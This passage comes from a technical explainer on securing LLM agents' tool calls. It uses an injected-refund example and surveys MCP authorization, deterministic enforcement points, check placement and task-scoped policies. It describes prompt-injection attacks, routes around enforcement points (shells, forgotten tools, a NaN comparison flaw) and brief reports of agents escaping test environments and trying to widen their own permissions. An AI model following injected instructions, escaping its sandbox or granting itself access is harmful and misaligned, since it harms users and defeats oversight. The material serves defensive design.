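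The design thus stops users from acting with the agent's rights, but an outsider may still be able to misuse the access a user already has. If that user is an employee with little access, the design may greatly reduce what the outsider can reach. The reduction is smaller for Ana, who can already move money and send mail.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

AWS's example connects the agent to each store with custom code. Many companies instead use servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so its rules affect how often a user's identity reaches the data. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the revision of 28 July, makes authorization optional. Its rules apply to servers that communicate over HTTP. A server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from its environment. Often this is a key that a developer put there, and the server gets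 whatever rights that key has.

If a server supports authorization, audience restriction is mandatory. The client, the program that connects the model to the server, must name the server when it requests a token and send the token with every HTTP request.

Many MCP servers only pass requests on to another service, so that service also needs the user's identity. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server to forward the token it received and requires it to use a separate token, issued by the authorization server of the service it calls. This prevents one token from being reused across services, but the rule does not require the separate token to represent the user. An MCP server in front of the payment service could validate Ana's token, then issue the refund under a service account with no limit, and still follow the rule. Ana's $500 limit would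 apply only if the MCP server checked it.

tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a blog post from May, reports an open request for the protocol to support on-behalf-of exchange explicitly, and says that companies currently improvise this step. The July revision kept the ban on forwarding and still does not prescribe an exchange that would preserve the user's identity.

Scopes are handled as a compromise between security and convenience. A client should begin with the few scopes it needs. If a later call requires more, the server refuses it and lists the missing scopes, and the client can ask the user to approve them. The client should request the new scopes together with the old ones to keep its earlier permissions. A token's permissions can therefore grow over a long session. Injected text could also start this process by making the planner propose a call outside the current scopes. Ana would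 then see a request for approval while expecting the assistant to handle a refund, and she might well accept it.

Scopes are also often too coarse for a rule like Ana's limit. The specification allows, but does not require, a server to determine which scopes it needs from a call's arguments, so a server could require a special scope for refunds above $500. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, a vendor's commentary on the release candidate, lists agent identity, per-request authorization, delegation and audit among the matters the specification still does not cover.

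*Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, an optional extension to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lets a company make some of these decisions centrally. An employee signs in once with the company's identity provider. The client asks the provider for a grant for a particular MCP server, and the provider checks the company's policy before issuing it. The client then exchanges the grant for an access token at that server's authorization server. If Ana's company has not approved her for the Finance server, her assistant will not get a token for it.

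The extension's documentation also says revocation takes effect immediately across all clients. This is possible for new tokens, but access tokens issued earlier may keep working until they expire, unless the server checks with the provider or receives notice of the revocation.

### Jobs with no user present

Every design so far starts with a user signing in. But if the company wants an assistant to process refund tickets overnight, there may be no signed-in user whose token it could exchange. McAdams (2025), in *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization*, observed that the core specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) did not cover this case. MCP now has an optional extension, described in its *OAuth Client Credentials* document, that lets an automated system connect without a user's authorization. Because the program signs in as itself, the planner is privileged.

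PromptQL's *User-authorized Multiplayer AI* argues against giving the agent its own account. PromptQL sells a product built on the alternative, in which an unattended job runs with the identity of the person who scheduled it or wrote its trigger. Each action can then be traced to a person, and the job's rights change when that person's do.

This requires a credential that outlasts the person's session. Jones and colleagues allow an authorization server to issue a refresh token when the user will not be present, and a program can trade that token for new access tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation likewise says the July revision's guidance on refresh tokens supports long-running tasks. But storing a refresh token weakens the protection of short expiry, because whoever steals it may be able to act for Ana long after she has gone home, until someone revokes the token.

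Ana's identity may also be a poor choice for the overnight job. PromptQL assumes that an agent's own account will have broad access, but a company can create one that can only issue refunds of up to $150 to the original card. An attacker who hides instructions in a ticket could do less with that account than with Ana's rights, which include sending contracts to anyone. But the company would have to maintain another set of permissions and record separately in its logs who set up the job.

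### One agent shared by several people

An assistant in a group chat receives instructions from people with different rights. If it has one account for the whole channel, every member gains that account's access. Under PromptQL's model, the agent instead has the rights of whoever is currently directing it, and those rights change when another person takes over. They apply when the agent retrieves earlier conversations and documents and when it calls tools.

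Passing the user's identity through protects the data when it is queried, but other people may read the answer. If a colleague in Finance asks for an invoice in a channel that Ana also reads, the invoice system correctly allows the request, and Ana sees the result in the chat even if she can't access the invoice herself. Preventing this would require checking who can read the channel before the agent posts there.

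People in the channel can also influence each other's requests. If Ana writes an instruction that the planner follows while working for the Finance colleague, the call runs with the colleague's rights, just as the diverted refund runs with Ana's. PromptQL lists this kind of influence as a risk of agents with accounts of their own. Its design removes the agent's broad privileges, but such an instruction can still use the privileges of the person directing the agent.

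A stricter rule would permit only what every participant may do:

reach ⊆ A(agent) ∩ A(user₁) ∩ … ∩ A(userₙ)

This would stop both leaks in the example, but adding one member with few rights would make the agent less useful for everyone. PromptQL presents avoiding this lowest common denominator as an advantage of its approach. A company that handles sensitive records in shared channels may reasonably prefer the restriction.

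### Services that accept only a service account

Older services and some new ones cannot accept a user's token. A payment system, for example, might accept only one key for the whole company. AWS considers the older pattern, in which the agent uses a service account and its code filters the data, suitable for information that is not specific to any user. In a variation, the service account's token also contains claims about the user. Those claims restrict access only if something reads and enforces them before the data comes back.

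It is safer to have a separate program hold the key instead of the agent. The program gets Ana's identity from her session, checks her limit and only then calls the payment system. Biometric Update describes a similar setup for access requests, in which a separate service holds the credential for changing access and the agent never receives it. The service reads the approved details from a workflow record, not from the agent's description of them.

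The program in front of the service has to reproduce access rules that a modern service would enforce itself, and a mistake in the program can expose everything the key gives access to. The program must also keep its own record of who made each request, stored where the planner cannot edit it.

### Users whose own rights are too wide

Passing on a user's identity also passes on every unnecessary permission the user has accumulated. If the finance director asks the assistant to handle ticket 812, the assistant's request to read invoices succeeds because the director may read them. The token exchange has worked and the service has applied the director's permissions correctly, but those permissions are too broad for the task.

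The company can reduce the user's permanent rights, which also helps when an attacker steals a password, but a finance director will still need many of those rights for other work. Biometric Update recommends delegating a task rather than a role. In its example, an employee wants to see one dashboard, and the assistant gets authority to submit one request for view access to it. That authority expires if unused, and a different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation.

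Token exchange can support this approach by issuing a token with a narrower scope. A related standard, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an application request permission for one action on one resource, such as a refund of $120 to the original card. The company still has to decide how much of a user's authority a task needs, and the service that receives the token has to enforce the narrower terms.

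## Checking each proposed call before it runs

The payment service accepted the diverted refund because Ana could have issued it herself. A narrower rule would stop it, for example that the assistant may send refunds only to the card the customer paid with. To apply such rules, a company can put an enforcement point in front of its services and send every proposed call through it. The check has three inputs and two possible results:

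decide(c, Γ, P) ∈ {allow, deny}

Here c is the planner's proposed call with its arguments. Γ is trusted context, such as the signed-in user and the session, and P is the policy; neither comes from the planner.

Security engineers divide this work between a decision point, which evaluates the policy, and an enforcement point, which intercepts the call and applies the result. *Mandato* (2026), a design for a proxy that checks agents' calls against signed mandates, keeps the enforcement point minimal. Its decision point consults the mandates, a revocation list, and counters of past use. Both are deterministic programs, so the same inputs always give the same result.

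### Why no model takes part in the decision

A company could instead ask a second language model whether a call looks legitimate, but if that model reads the conversation, it also reads the hidden instructions in ticket 812. Shah and Kathrotia warn in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that attackers can therefore target model-based checks with injected text.

Checking calls with a model also takes more time and computation than a deterministic check. *NOMOS* (2026) reports a reimplementation of PolicyGuard, a system in which a model reads the full dialogue before every call that changes something. Across 250 simulated airline conversations, PolicyGuard's checks added 347 model calls and raised the average running time by 74%. A deterministic check took microseconds and required no model calls.

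Ordinary code can still make fairly detailed decisions because it can look up current records. The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) read the database before each change and test the proposed call against a coded rule, such as the conditions for cancelling an airline reservation. On a simulated customer-service benchmark, they prevented a meaningful share of the cases where an agent would have silently left the database in the wrong state.

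But a deterministic rule can be consistently wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes its own rules as an executable specification, not as proof that the policy is complete. If Ana's company forgets to restrict where refunds can be sent, its enforcement point will approve the diverted refund every time.

### ScopeGate's five stages

Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate to provide the check that the audited frameworks lacked. Its policy lists the tools an agent may use and, for each tool, the permitted values of certain arguments, any monetary limit and whether a call needs an idempotency key. This identifier stays the same when a program repeats a request, so the receiving service can recognise the repeat.

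Suppose the company's policy allows refunds of up to $500 to the original card and requires a key. ScopeGate runs its tests in order and rejects the call at the first failure.

| Stage | Test | $120 to the original card | $450 to another account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Does the policy list this tool? | Passes | Passes |
| Authorization | Does each restricted argument have a permitted value? | Passes | Refused |
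| Money ceiling | Is the amount a finite number between 0 and $500? | Passes | Not reached |
| Idempotency | Does the trusted context contain a key? | Passes | Not reached |
| Default deny | Has the call passed every test? | Allowed | Not reached |

ScopeGate stops the diverted refund by comparing the account number with a list that the planner cannot edit. The $450 refund is below the money ceiling, so the ceiling would not have stopped it.

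The idempotency test matters when a response gets lost. If the payment service issues the $120 refund but its reply times out, the planner may try again and the customer could receive $240. ScopeGate only checks that a key is present, so the payment service must detect the repeat itself. The key must also stay the same when the call is retried. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, suggests building it from the meaning of the action, such as the word "refund" and the order number, because a framework may create a new identifier when it reruns a step. Zhou and Zhang point out that a planner may react to a timeout by changing the arguments or splitting the request, which would change any key computed from the arguments. A key based on the order number would still match, but it would also block a legitimate second refund on the same order.

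The same policy can block two of the other harmful acts. If the policy lists no tool for reading invoices, the invoice read fails at the scope stage. If it lets the assistant email only the customer who opened the ticket, the contract email fails at the authorization stage, though Ana can still email other people herself. The leaked note still passes because it goes to the right customer, and no one can list the permitted values for free text such as the body of an email.

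### Keeping the policy out of the planner's reach

Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of the policy may come from model output also covers data that the model can change through its tools. Suppose the enforcement point reads the customer's card from account record 77, and the assistant also has a tool for correcting account records. The hidden text could make the planner change the card in the record and then request a refund to the new card. The two cards would match, so the check would allow the refund. The company should take the card from the payment service's record of the original charge, which the assistant cannot edit.

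Mellafe Zuvic also requires the policy to stay fixed for the whole conversation, so that nobody can alter it between the check and the action. This conflicts with Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered permissions, because a refund limit loaded at the start will be out of date if Ana's limit changes during the conversation. One solution would be a fixed policy that permits refunds up to the employee's current limit, which the enforcement point would look up through a connection the planner cannot use.

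Rules in the planner's instructions do not count as policy in this sense, because nothing enforces them. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of developers' instruction files for agents, which found that 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the surrounding software. Such rules can also disappear during a long session, when the software summarises earlier text to save space. In one set of tests they cite, summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. If the company tells the planner in its prompt never to refund more than $150, a summary may have dropped that rule by the time the planner handles a refund.

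Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing each user approval, and a count of how often the agent has used it, outside the prompt where the agent cannot change them. Otherwise an agent that retries a step or restarts after a crash could use one approval several times.

### Why an error has to mean refusal

An early version of ScopeGate had a flaw that shows how easily a check can approve a value its developer never considered. Many programming languages have a special numeric value called NaN, "not a number", for results that have no meaningful value. Any test of whether NaN is greater or less than another number gives the answer "false". A developer might write the refund ceiling as:

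if amount > 500, refuse

With an amount of NaN, the comparison is false, so the code does not refuse. The planner supplies the amount, which means an attacker who controls the planner could choose this value. Mellafe Zuvic's own tests found the flaw, and the current version requires evidence that the amount is acceptable:

finite(amount) and 0 ≤ amount ≤ 500

NaN and infinity fail this test. The code also rejects the values "true" and "false", which some languages treat as 1 and 0. A payment service might well reject an amount of NaN anyway, but the check should not depend on that.

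ScopeGate applies the same principle to crashes. If anything goes wrong during the decision, such as an argument arriving in a form that the code can't compare, ScopeGate refuses the call. If errors led to approval, an attacker would only have to find an input that breaks the check. The drawback is that legitimate refunds also stop when the policy service goes down.

### What the tests of ScopeGate cover

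Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 fixed ways of getting an unauthorized call past ScopeGate, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. The attempts included account numbers with invisible characters or lookalike letters, misspelled tool names, arguments of the wrong type, odd amounts and missing keys.

In a second test, the language model GLM-5.2 acted as an adaptive attacker, receiving the reason for each refusal so that it could adjust its next attempt. Over 40 rounds it made 29 unauthorized attempts, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a simulated payment assistant, two cheaper models read a deceptive message, and each proposed an unauthorized payout in all ten of its trials. ScopeGate refused those payouts too.

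These results show that the code does what its policy specifies on the inputs tried. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do. Zero successes in 29 independent random attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, and these attempts were not independent because they came from one model in one run. The payments were mocked, and the same person wrote the control and the fixed tests. Mellafe Zuvic lists longer attacks, timing attacks and attempts to corrupt the policy through other agents as future work.

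A check that refused every call would get the same perfect security scores, so the number of legitimate calls it blocks matters too. Surapani and colleagues complain that studies almost always omit this number. Mellafe Zuvic reports that ScopeGate blocked none of ten legitimate calls in the main comparison. But ten calls are too few to tell whether it would block legitimate refunds at a busy refund desk, where some customers have closed their cards or ask for store credit instead.

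### Where to put the check

ScopeGate can run inside the application, in a small proxy on the same machine, or at a central gateway that serves many agents. Mellafe Zuvic tested it only inside the application but argues that it protects equally well in all three places, provided that every call with an effect passes through it and the policy stays out of the planner's reach. Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to place a check, since one close to the model has more information about the task but one close to the resource is harder to bypass.

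| Placement | Information available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the application | The task, the session and earlier steps | Code that calls a tool by another route skips the check |
| Local proxy | The call, plus whatever the application passes on | The company must run and update one beside every agent |
| Central gateway | Calls and tokens from all agents | A failure can stop every agent at once |
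| In each service | The resource and the caller's token | Usually no information about the task |

#### Inside the application

A check inside the application can use everything the orchestration layer has recorded, but it also depends on how the framework controls the run. Khan tested that control in six frameworks by examining runs that paused for human approval. In the five that can ask for approval before a tool runs, the pause stopped only the call that needed approval, and the planner's other calls from the same step went ahead. The customer could therefore receive the confirmation email while Ana is still deciding whether to approve the refund, and she might then refuse it.

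When live models drove the unmodified frameworks, an action went through during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more ordinary benchmark tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the problem occurred only when injected text triggered it. Khan proposes SoundGate, a separate program that holds every action marked as needing approval until someone decides. It added about one millisecond to each write.

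#### Local proxies and central gateways

A local proxy, often called a sidecar, runs beside the agent and intercepts its outgoing calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for fast local checks and suggests forwarding calls to a central gateway for rules that concern several agents, such as a shared budget. The guide considers a central gateway simpler to run and audit but warns that it can become a bottleneck. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) combines the two by managing the policy centrally and enforcing it next to each agent. The company then has to keep every copy of the policy current. If Ana's limit changes and her assistant's proxy misses the update, the proxy keeps enforcing the old limit.

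A gateway needs to examine each call's arguments as well as the tool's name. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program are running. The tool is routine, but a call that sets the number to zero shuts the program down. The paper's gateway therefore sends details of the agent, user, tool, arguments and session to a policy engine, a program that evaluates rules written in a dedicated language.

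Companies can make a gateway hard to bypass by restricting which connections their services accept. In *Mandato*, the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, which must prove its identity with a cryptographic key. If the planner found the payment server's address and tried to connect directly, the server would reject the connection. The agent and the server need no new code, because the company only changes the address the agent connects to.

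#### In each service

Michael Schwartz, who runs the identity software company Gluu, would put a policy engine in every service rather than rely on a gateway. In Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*, he argues that treating the gateway as sufficient means trusting all the traffic beyond it, which zero trust is supposed to avoid.

Suppose an attacker takes over the company's mail server, which sits behind the gateway. If the payment service accepts any request from the internal network, the attacker can issue refunds without going through the gateway's check. *Mandato*'s restriction would block this attack, but the payment service would then approve whatever the proxy forwards. A mistake in the proxy's policy would therefore affect every service behind it. A check in the payment service would still apply Ana's $500 limit.

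The drawback is that every service needs a policy engine, and someone has to keep the engines' rules consistent. Schwartz acknowledges that each engine would also produce its own log of decisions, leaving security staff with far more data to interpret. A company might reasonably start with the services that move money or change records, and leave those that only return public information behind the gateway.

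#### One refusal traced through the placements

Surapani and colleagues use a worked example, not an experiment, to show which decisions each placement makes possible. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the system grants it permission to read that week's calendar. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The software labels the text of the invitations as untrusted when it arrives. When the planner proposes to read the salary from the HR system, the enforcement point blocks the call because the task does not include HR data and the arguments come from untrusted text. It also blocks the planner's next proposal, to send the email. The enforcement point records its decisions, and the user can confirm the block, approve the action once or narrow what the assistant may do.

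Neither refusal requires software to recognise the invitation as malicious. But the email decision depends on where the check takes place:

- A guard next to the model has the tool name and arguments but not their origin, unless other software supplies it. If a second agent calls the email tool directly, the guard never receives the call.
- A wrapper around the email tool can block outside recipients. It can't distinguish this email from an outside email that the user requested.
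- A gateway in front of the email service receives a valid token and an outside address. It has to allow all outside emails or none.
- A guard in the orchestration layer can make the full decision if it has the labels that record where text came from.
- A check in the email service can stop a call that went around the orchestration layer.

Surapani and colleagues conclude that companies should combine several placements, since none has both the history of the task and control of the final action. Their example is easier than Ana's because the calendar task needs neither HR data nor email, so a simple list of permitted tools would have stopped both calls. Ana's task needs the refund and email tools, and a rule blocking all outside recipients would prevent the assistant from writing to the customer.

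Surapani and colleagues estimate that a decision involving the task, the chain of delegation and the origin of the arguments could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and a session can include hundreds of calls. At 100 milliseconds each, 100 calls would add ten seconds. Simple checks are much faster. Shah and Kathrotia measured a median of 22 microseconds to check and record a tool call in their own software. Saving time is therefore a weak reason to skip a comparison of account numbers, but delay may limit how much context a company can evaluate on every call.

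### No tool that changes permissions

These checks assume that only a person can change the planner's permissions. If the planner has a tool that can grant access or edit the policy, it can widen its permissions in one call and use the new ones in a later call. The enforcement point will allow both because each complies with the policy in force when it is made.

A planner may try to change a permission directly even without an attacker, as Vivek Vuppala's test assistant did. In Biometric Update, he recommends letting the agent check access but allowing only a separate service to change it. Before making a change, the service checks that an authorised person has approved it, that the employee is still eligible and that the approver still has the authority to grant it.

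The approval step needs the same protection, because if the agent can press the "approve" button, an approval isn't evidence of what a person wanted. For risky requests, Vuppala suggests a confirmation that the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a physical passkey. He would also test the system by giving the agent a verified user and an urgent deadline and letting it try to grant access. The application should refuse and leave the user's permissions unchanged.

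Quarry Systems applies the same separation in Agora, software that lets a planner assign jobs to other agents, called workers. *The privilege boundary*, from Quarry Systems, allows only people, or automated processes that people review, to define what a worker is or may do. The planner can only choose among existing workers and give them jobs. If it could define new ones, text hidden in a document might lead it to create a worker that runs an attacker's code, or to insert instructions that would apply to every later job.

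Agora's developers enforce this with an automated test. Whenever they build the software, the test compares the tools available to the planner with a list of nine names. The build fails if there is any difference, so nobody can add a permission-changing tool by accident. Quarry Systems' *ADR-0005*, the record of the original decision, lists only six tools. The developers have since added three for submitting and following jobs. Adding a tool also requires changing the test.

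The test compares names, so it would not detect a change that gave an existing tool the power to change permissions. It also covers only the tools that the planner calls directly. Agora's command-line program can still define workers, so if a worker had access to that program and a suitable credential, the planner might be able to assign it the job of defining a new worker.

Surapani and colleagues extend the concern to agents that install software or connect to new tool servers as they run. An agent that installs a package can do whatever the package can do, even though nobody has changed its permissions. They suggest tying the agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its configuration, so that any change would invalidate the credentials and require new authorization.

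### Paths around the check

An enforcement point has no effect on an action that never reaches it. The usual routes around it are a command shell, open network access and a tool that a developer forgot to connect to the check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* notes that a gateway cannot control what happens inside an environment where an agent runs code. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under evaluation had reached real systems outside the test environment.

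Developers can reduce the risk by routing every tool through a common wrapper, but omitting one tool is enough to defeat this safeguard. In Khan's comparison of two network policies, the forgotten tool works normally under open network access, and nobody notices that its actions go unchecked. If the operating system blocks every destination except the enforcement point, the tool fails the first time someone uses it, and a developer has to fix it.

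Khan tested this restriction with five frameworks. Each passed its tests while the operating system blocked connections that would have bypassed the check. The planners were scripts, so they did not need to contact a model provider. An assistant that uses a hosted model would need that connection, and the company would have to prevent it from carrying other traffic.

Network restrictions also leave other routes open. A tool might write to a shared file that another program acts on, or pass data to a program on the same machine through a local connection or shared memory. In Khan's demonstration, a tool could use all three routes until further operating system rules blocked them. Tools that must write files then need exceptions for particular folders.

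It is hard to be sure that no unchecked path remains. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating system that checks agents' tool calls. An earlier version of the paper claimed that all 123 paths went through the check, but the current version withdraws that claim because six paths for direct requests to the operating system were still unchecked. Existing tools can also create new paths. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a tool begins forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, the gateway records a fingerprint of each tool's description when someone approves it, but that fingerprint would not reveal a change in what the tool does.

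For the refund assistant, the company should therefore try the forbidden routes itself. A direct connection to the payment service from the machine that runs the planner's code should fail, and so should a request that uses any credential stored on that machine. The company would need to repeat this test whenever it adds or updates a tool.

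## Giving the planner less than the user has

To settle ticket 812, Ana only needs to read two records, issue one refund and send one email. A service that checks only her identity still lets an assistant following the hidden text use all her other rights. A fixed policy like ScopeGate's is narrower, but it must allow everything the assistant's tasks might require. If Ana sometimes asks the assistant to send a contract to a client's lawyer, the policy must let it read contracts and write to outside addresses, which allows the contract email through again.

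A company can close this gap by giving the planner a separate set of permissions for each task. The planner can then do only what both this set and the existing ones allow. Working out what the new set should contain is difficult, because Ana describes the task in a sentence and the enforcement point needs exact rules.

### How much authority a task leaves unused

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site for storing code, with a common type of token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools there. A token with only those rights would have stopped a reported attack in which text in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's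 private repositories. But the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, so a permanently narrow token would not work either.

Whether an action is excessive therefore depends on the request. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, apply this idea to skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. For an action a and a user's prompt p, their definition amounts to

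excessive(a, p) = not authorized(a, p) or unnecessary(a, p)

Wu and colleagues test whether an action is necessary by removing it, running the skill again and checking whether the user still gets what they asked for. By their definition, the email to Ana's customer is necessary when she asks for a confirmation and excessive when she asks only for a summary of the ticket. One real skill, meant to chart a user's hours of focused work from local records, also told the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect the user's command history. Wu and colleagues confirmed excessive actions in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or about 10%.

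Planners do not reliably limit themselves to the privileges they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases, although a less powerful one would have been enough.

### Narrowing by tool, argument, data and time

The simplest task policy is a list of tools. For ticket 812, it would include the tools for reading tickets, reading account records, issuing refunds and sending email, and leave out those for reading contracts and invoices. Like tool exposure, this policy would still allow the diverted refund.

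*Beyond OAuth* (2026) finds the same weakness in OAuth scopes, which name an operation but not the values that a user's task implies. A narrower policy would also limit the arguments, so that the refund tool could only refund $120 to the original card.

A policy can also limit the data that a permitted call returns. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) does this for agents that use a web browser, by hiding parts of a page that the agent doesn't have permission to see. In Ana's company, the same approach could return account record 77 without the internal discount limit. However, AC4A leaves any part of a page visible if no rule mentions it, so a developer who forgot to label the discount field would expose it.

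Permissions can also expire. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with a small baseline and borrow further authority for a limited time, within a range set by its owner. Each loan uses up part of a budget. Its cost depends on the power of the operation, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The cost also rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination of properties, according to the multiplier

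s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the combination that the session already has. In their example, the forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel that sends data out or changes something. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of these properties and 3 with two, and the system refuses any request that would add the third.

This rule would be too strict for Ana's task. After reading the customer's ticket and the account record, her assistant would have two of the three properties, so the system would refuse a legitimate refund. The company would have to split the task between sessions or write a different rule. Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well the scheme works in practice.

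### Turning a request into a policy

#### AC4A

A permission in AC4A combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for January 2026. Resources can contain one another, so permission to read a year includes all of its months. Suppose an agent asks for the events from 1 January to 15 February. A function written by the calendar's developers translates the call into the permissions it needs, which are to read January and February. AC4A then subtracts the permissions that the agent holds:

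remaining = needed − held

The system allows a call only if the agent has every permission the call needs. If a call needs data from January and February but the agent may read only January's, the call fails. A dashboard shows the missing permission, so the user can see what they would have to add.

AC4A cannot check the developers' translation. If their function reported that this call needed access only to January's events, the agent could read February's events without permission.

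#### Progent

Users can write AC4A permissions by hand, but few people would do that for every request. In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues have a language model write the policy. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools, and returns rules such as:

allow refund when amount ≤ 120 and destination = original card

Ordinary code compares every proposed call with these rules. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow one, and a call that matches no rule fails. The planner then receives an error message and can continue with the rest of the task.

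The user's request often lacks details needed to write the policy. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy only lets the agent search for that email. The agent then finds that the list calls for posting a summary of recent messages to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model therefore proposes a second policy that adds tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, a third policy restricts posting to that name.

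Progent handles additions and restrictions differently. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A solver, which is a program that decides whether logical statements are true, tests whether a proposed policy P′ satisfies

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent applies a policy update immediately if the new policy allows nothing that the old one refused. Otherwise, the update needs approval. In the developers' tests, 6% of updates needed approval.

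#### MiniScope and learned permissions

MiniScope chooses among the OAuth permissions that services already offer. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026), it works out which permissions contain others across ten applications. It then finds the lowest-cost set under a chosen cost model and asks the user to approve it. Such a method can't restrict access more finely than the available permissions allow. If the payment service has a single permission for issuing refunds, choosing among permissions can't limit Ana's assistant to $120.

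A fourth method predicts what the user would allow. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that learns from a person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. When the model was highly confident, it was right 94.4% of the time, so about one in 18 of those decisions was wrong. Without any history for the person, its accuracy was 66.9%.

A model that accurately predicts people's data-sharing decisions would also repeat their mistakes. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reports that about 90% of the study's participants shared data that a task did not need in at least some scenarios. Participants also withheld social security numbers almost half the time, even for tasks that would require them.

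### When a model writes the policy

Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of a policy may come from model output would exclude Progent. Under that rule, someone at Ana's company would have to write a policy for each request, or at least each type of request. Progent instead controls what the model reads and what its output can change.

The model writes the first policy before anyone opens ticket 812, so it has not yet read the hidden text. Shi and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks with planted injections. The first policy alone reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 2.5%. Tool descriptions could still carry an injection, because the model reads them too and an outsider may have written them.

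Updates are riskier because they depend on what the tools return. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result may cause Progent to relax its limits. Progent has two safeguards. First, the model decides whether an update might be needed before it sees the result. Second, after the model reads the result and proposes a policy, the solver compares that policy with the old one. Hidden text might lead the model to add the attacker's account, but the solver would still classify the change as an expansion.

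The protection then depends on who or what approves expansions of the policy. When Progent approved all of them automatically, 1.0% of attacks succeeded, a lower rate than with the fixed first policy. Refusing every expansion lowered the rate slightly further. Attacks that told the model to widen the policy raised the rate only slightly. These tests used GPT-4o, and Shi and colleagues wrote or chose the attacks, so the figures may not hold against a more persistent attacker.

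AC4A also has a mode in which a model grants missing permissions without asking anyone. Sharma and Grossman call this mode "not secure at all" apart from the log it keeps.

Even an update that passes the solver's test can help an attacker. Suppose Ana's request did not mention the card, so the first policy allows a refund to any account. The hidden text could lead the model to restrict refunds to the attacker's account. The solver would accept the update because the new policy allows fewer calls. The attacker gains no new authority, but the new policy blocks the correct refund and still allows the harmful one.

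A fixed rule written by a person can prevent this. Progent applies such rules before the model's policy, and the model cannot override their prohibitions. If the company prohibits refunds to anything but the original card, that rule holds whatever policy the model writes for ticket 812.

### Measuring what a defence leaves open

An attack success rate only covers calls that the planner proposed. *Beyond OAuth* reports that its system blocked every adversarial call on AgentDojo and in one other deployment. But a planner that ignores an injection also produces a good score, even if the defence would have allowed the attacker's call. To separate the defence's effect from the planner's, *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) presents defences with calls that a run never made.

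Ajar uses AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, each of which comes with a correct sequence of calls. In one task, a user asks an agent to adjust the rent according to a landlord's notice. The agent should read the notice, list the scheduled payments and raise payment 7 from 1,100 to 1,200. An injection in the notice is meant to redirect payment 6 to an attacker.

Ajar replays the correct sequence, pausing at each point where the agent could act to submit possible next calls to the defence and record which ones it allows. Some of these calls are needed for the task, while the others use an unnecessary tool, change the arguments of a correct call or copy a call specified in an injection. Ajar tests the defence without a planner, so a weak defence can't look effective just because the planner chose safe calls. It ran 10,471 tests built from 3,551 different calls.

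#### Weighting the calls by harm

Ajar gives each unneeded call a weight of 1, 3, 9 or 27, according to whether someone can undo it and whom it affects. The leakage of a defence is the weighted share of unneeded calls that it allows:

leakage = Σ w(c) · allowed(c) / Σ w(c)

Both sums cover all unneeded calls c. The weight of call c is w(c), and allowed(c) is 1 if the defence allows the call and 0 if it refuses it.

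Suppose we test two invented defences on four calls that Ana's task does not need:

| Kind of call | Weight | Example | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, affects only the user | 1 | Read another ticket | Allows | Refuses |
| Reversible, affects someone else | 3 | Invite the customer to a meeting | Allows | Refuses |
| Irreversible, affects only the user | 9 | Permanently delete one of Ana's drafts | Refuses | Refuses |
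| Irreversible, affects someone else or moves money | 27 | Refund $450 to another account | Refuses | Allows |

The weights add up to 40. Defence A has a leakage of (1 + 3) / 40 = 0.10, and Defence B has 27 / 40 = 0.675. If all calls counted equally, A would look worse because it allows two of the four calls and B allows only one.

A defence that refuses every call has zero leakage, so Ajar also measures how many of the needed calls each defence allows. In separate runs, it measures how many tasks a planner completes.

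#### Results for five defences

For comparison, Sharma and colleagues report a leakage of 0.3551 for a list of the tool names each task needs, because the list does not restrict the arguments. An "oracle" that takes the permitted arguments from the benchmark's own solutions has a leakage of 0.0020. No real defence has those solutions, and even the oracle blocked a needed call in 21 of the 92 tasks where Ajar could grade this.

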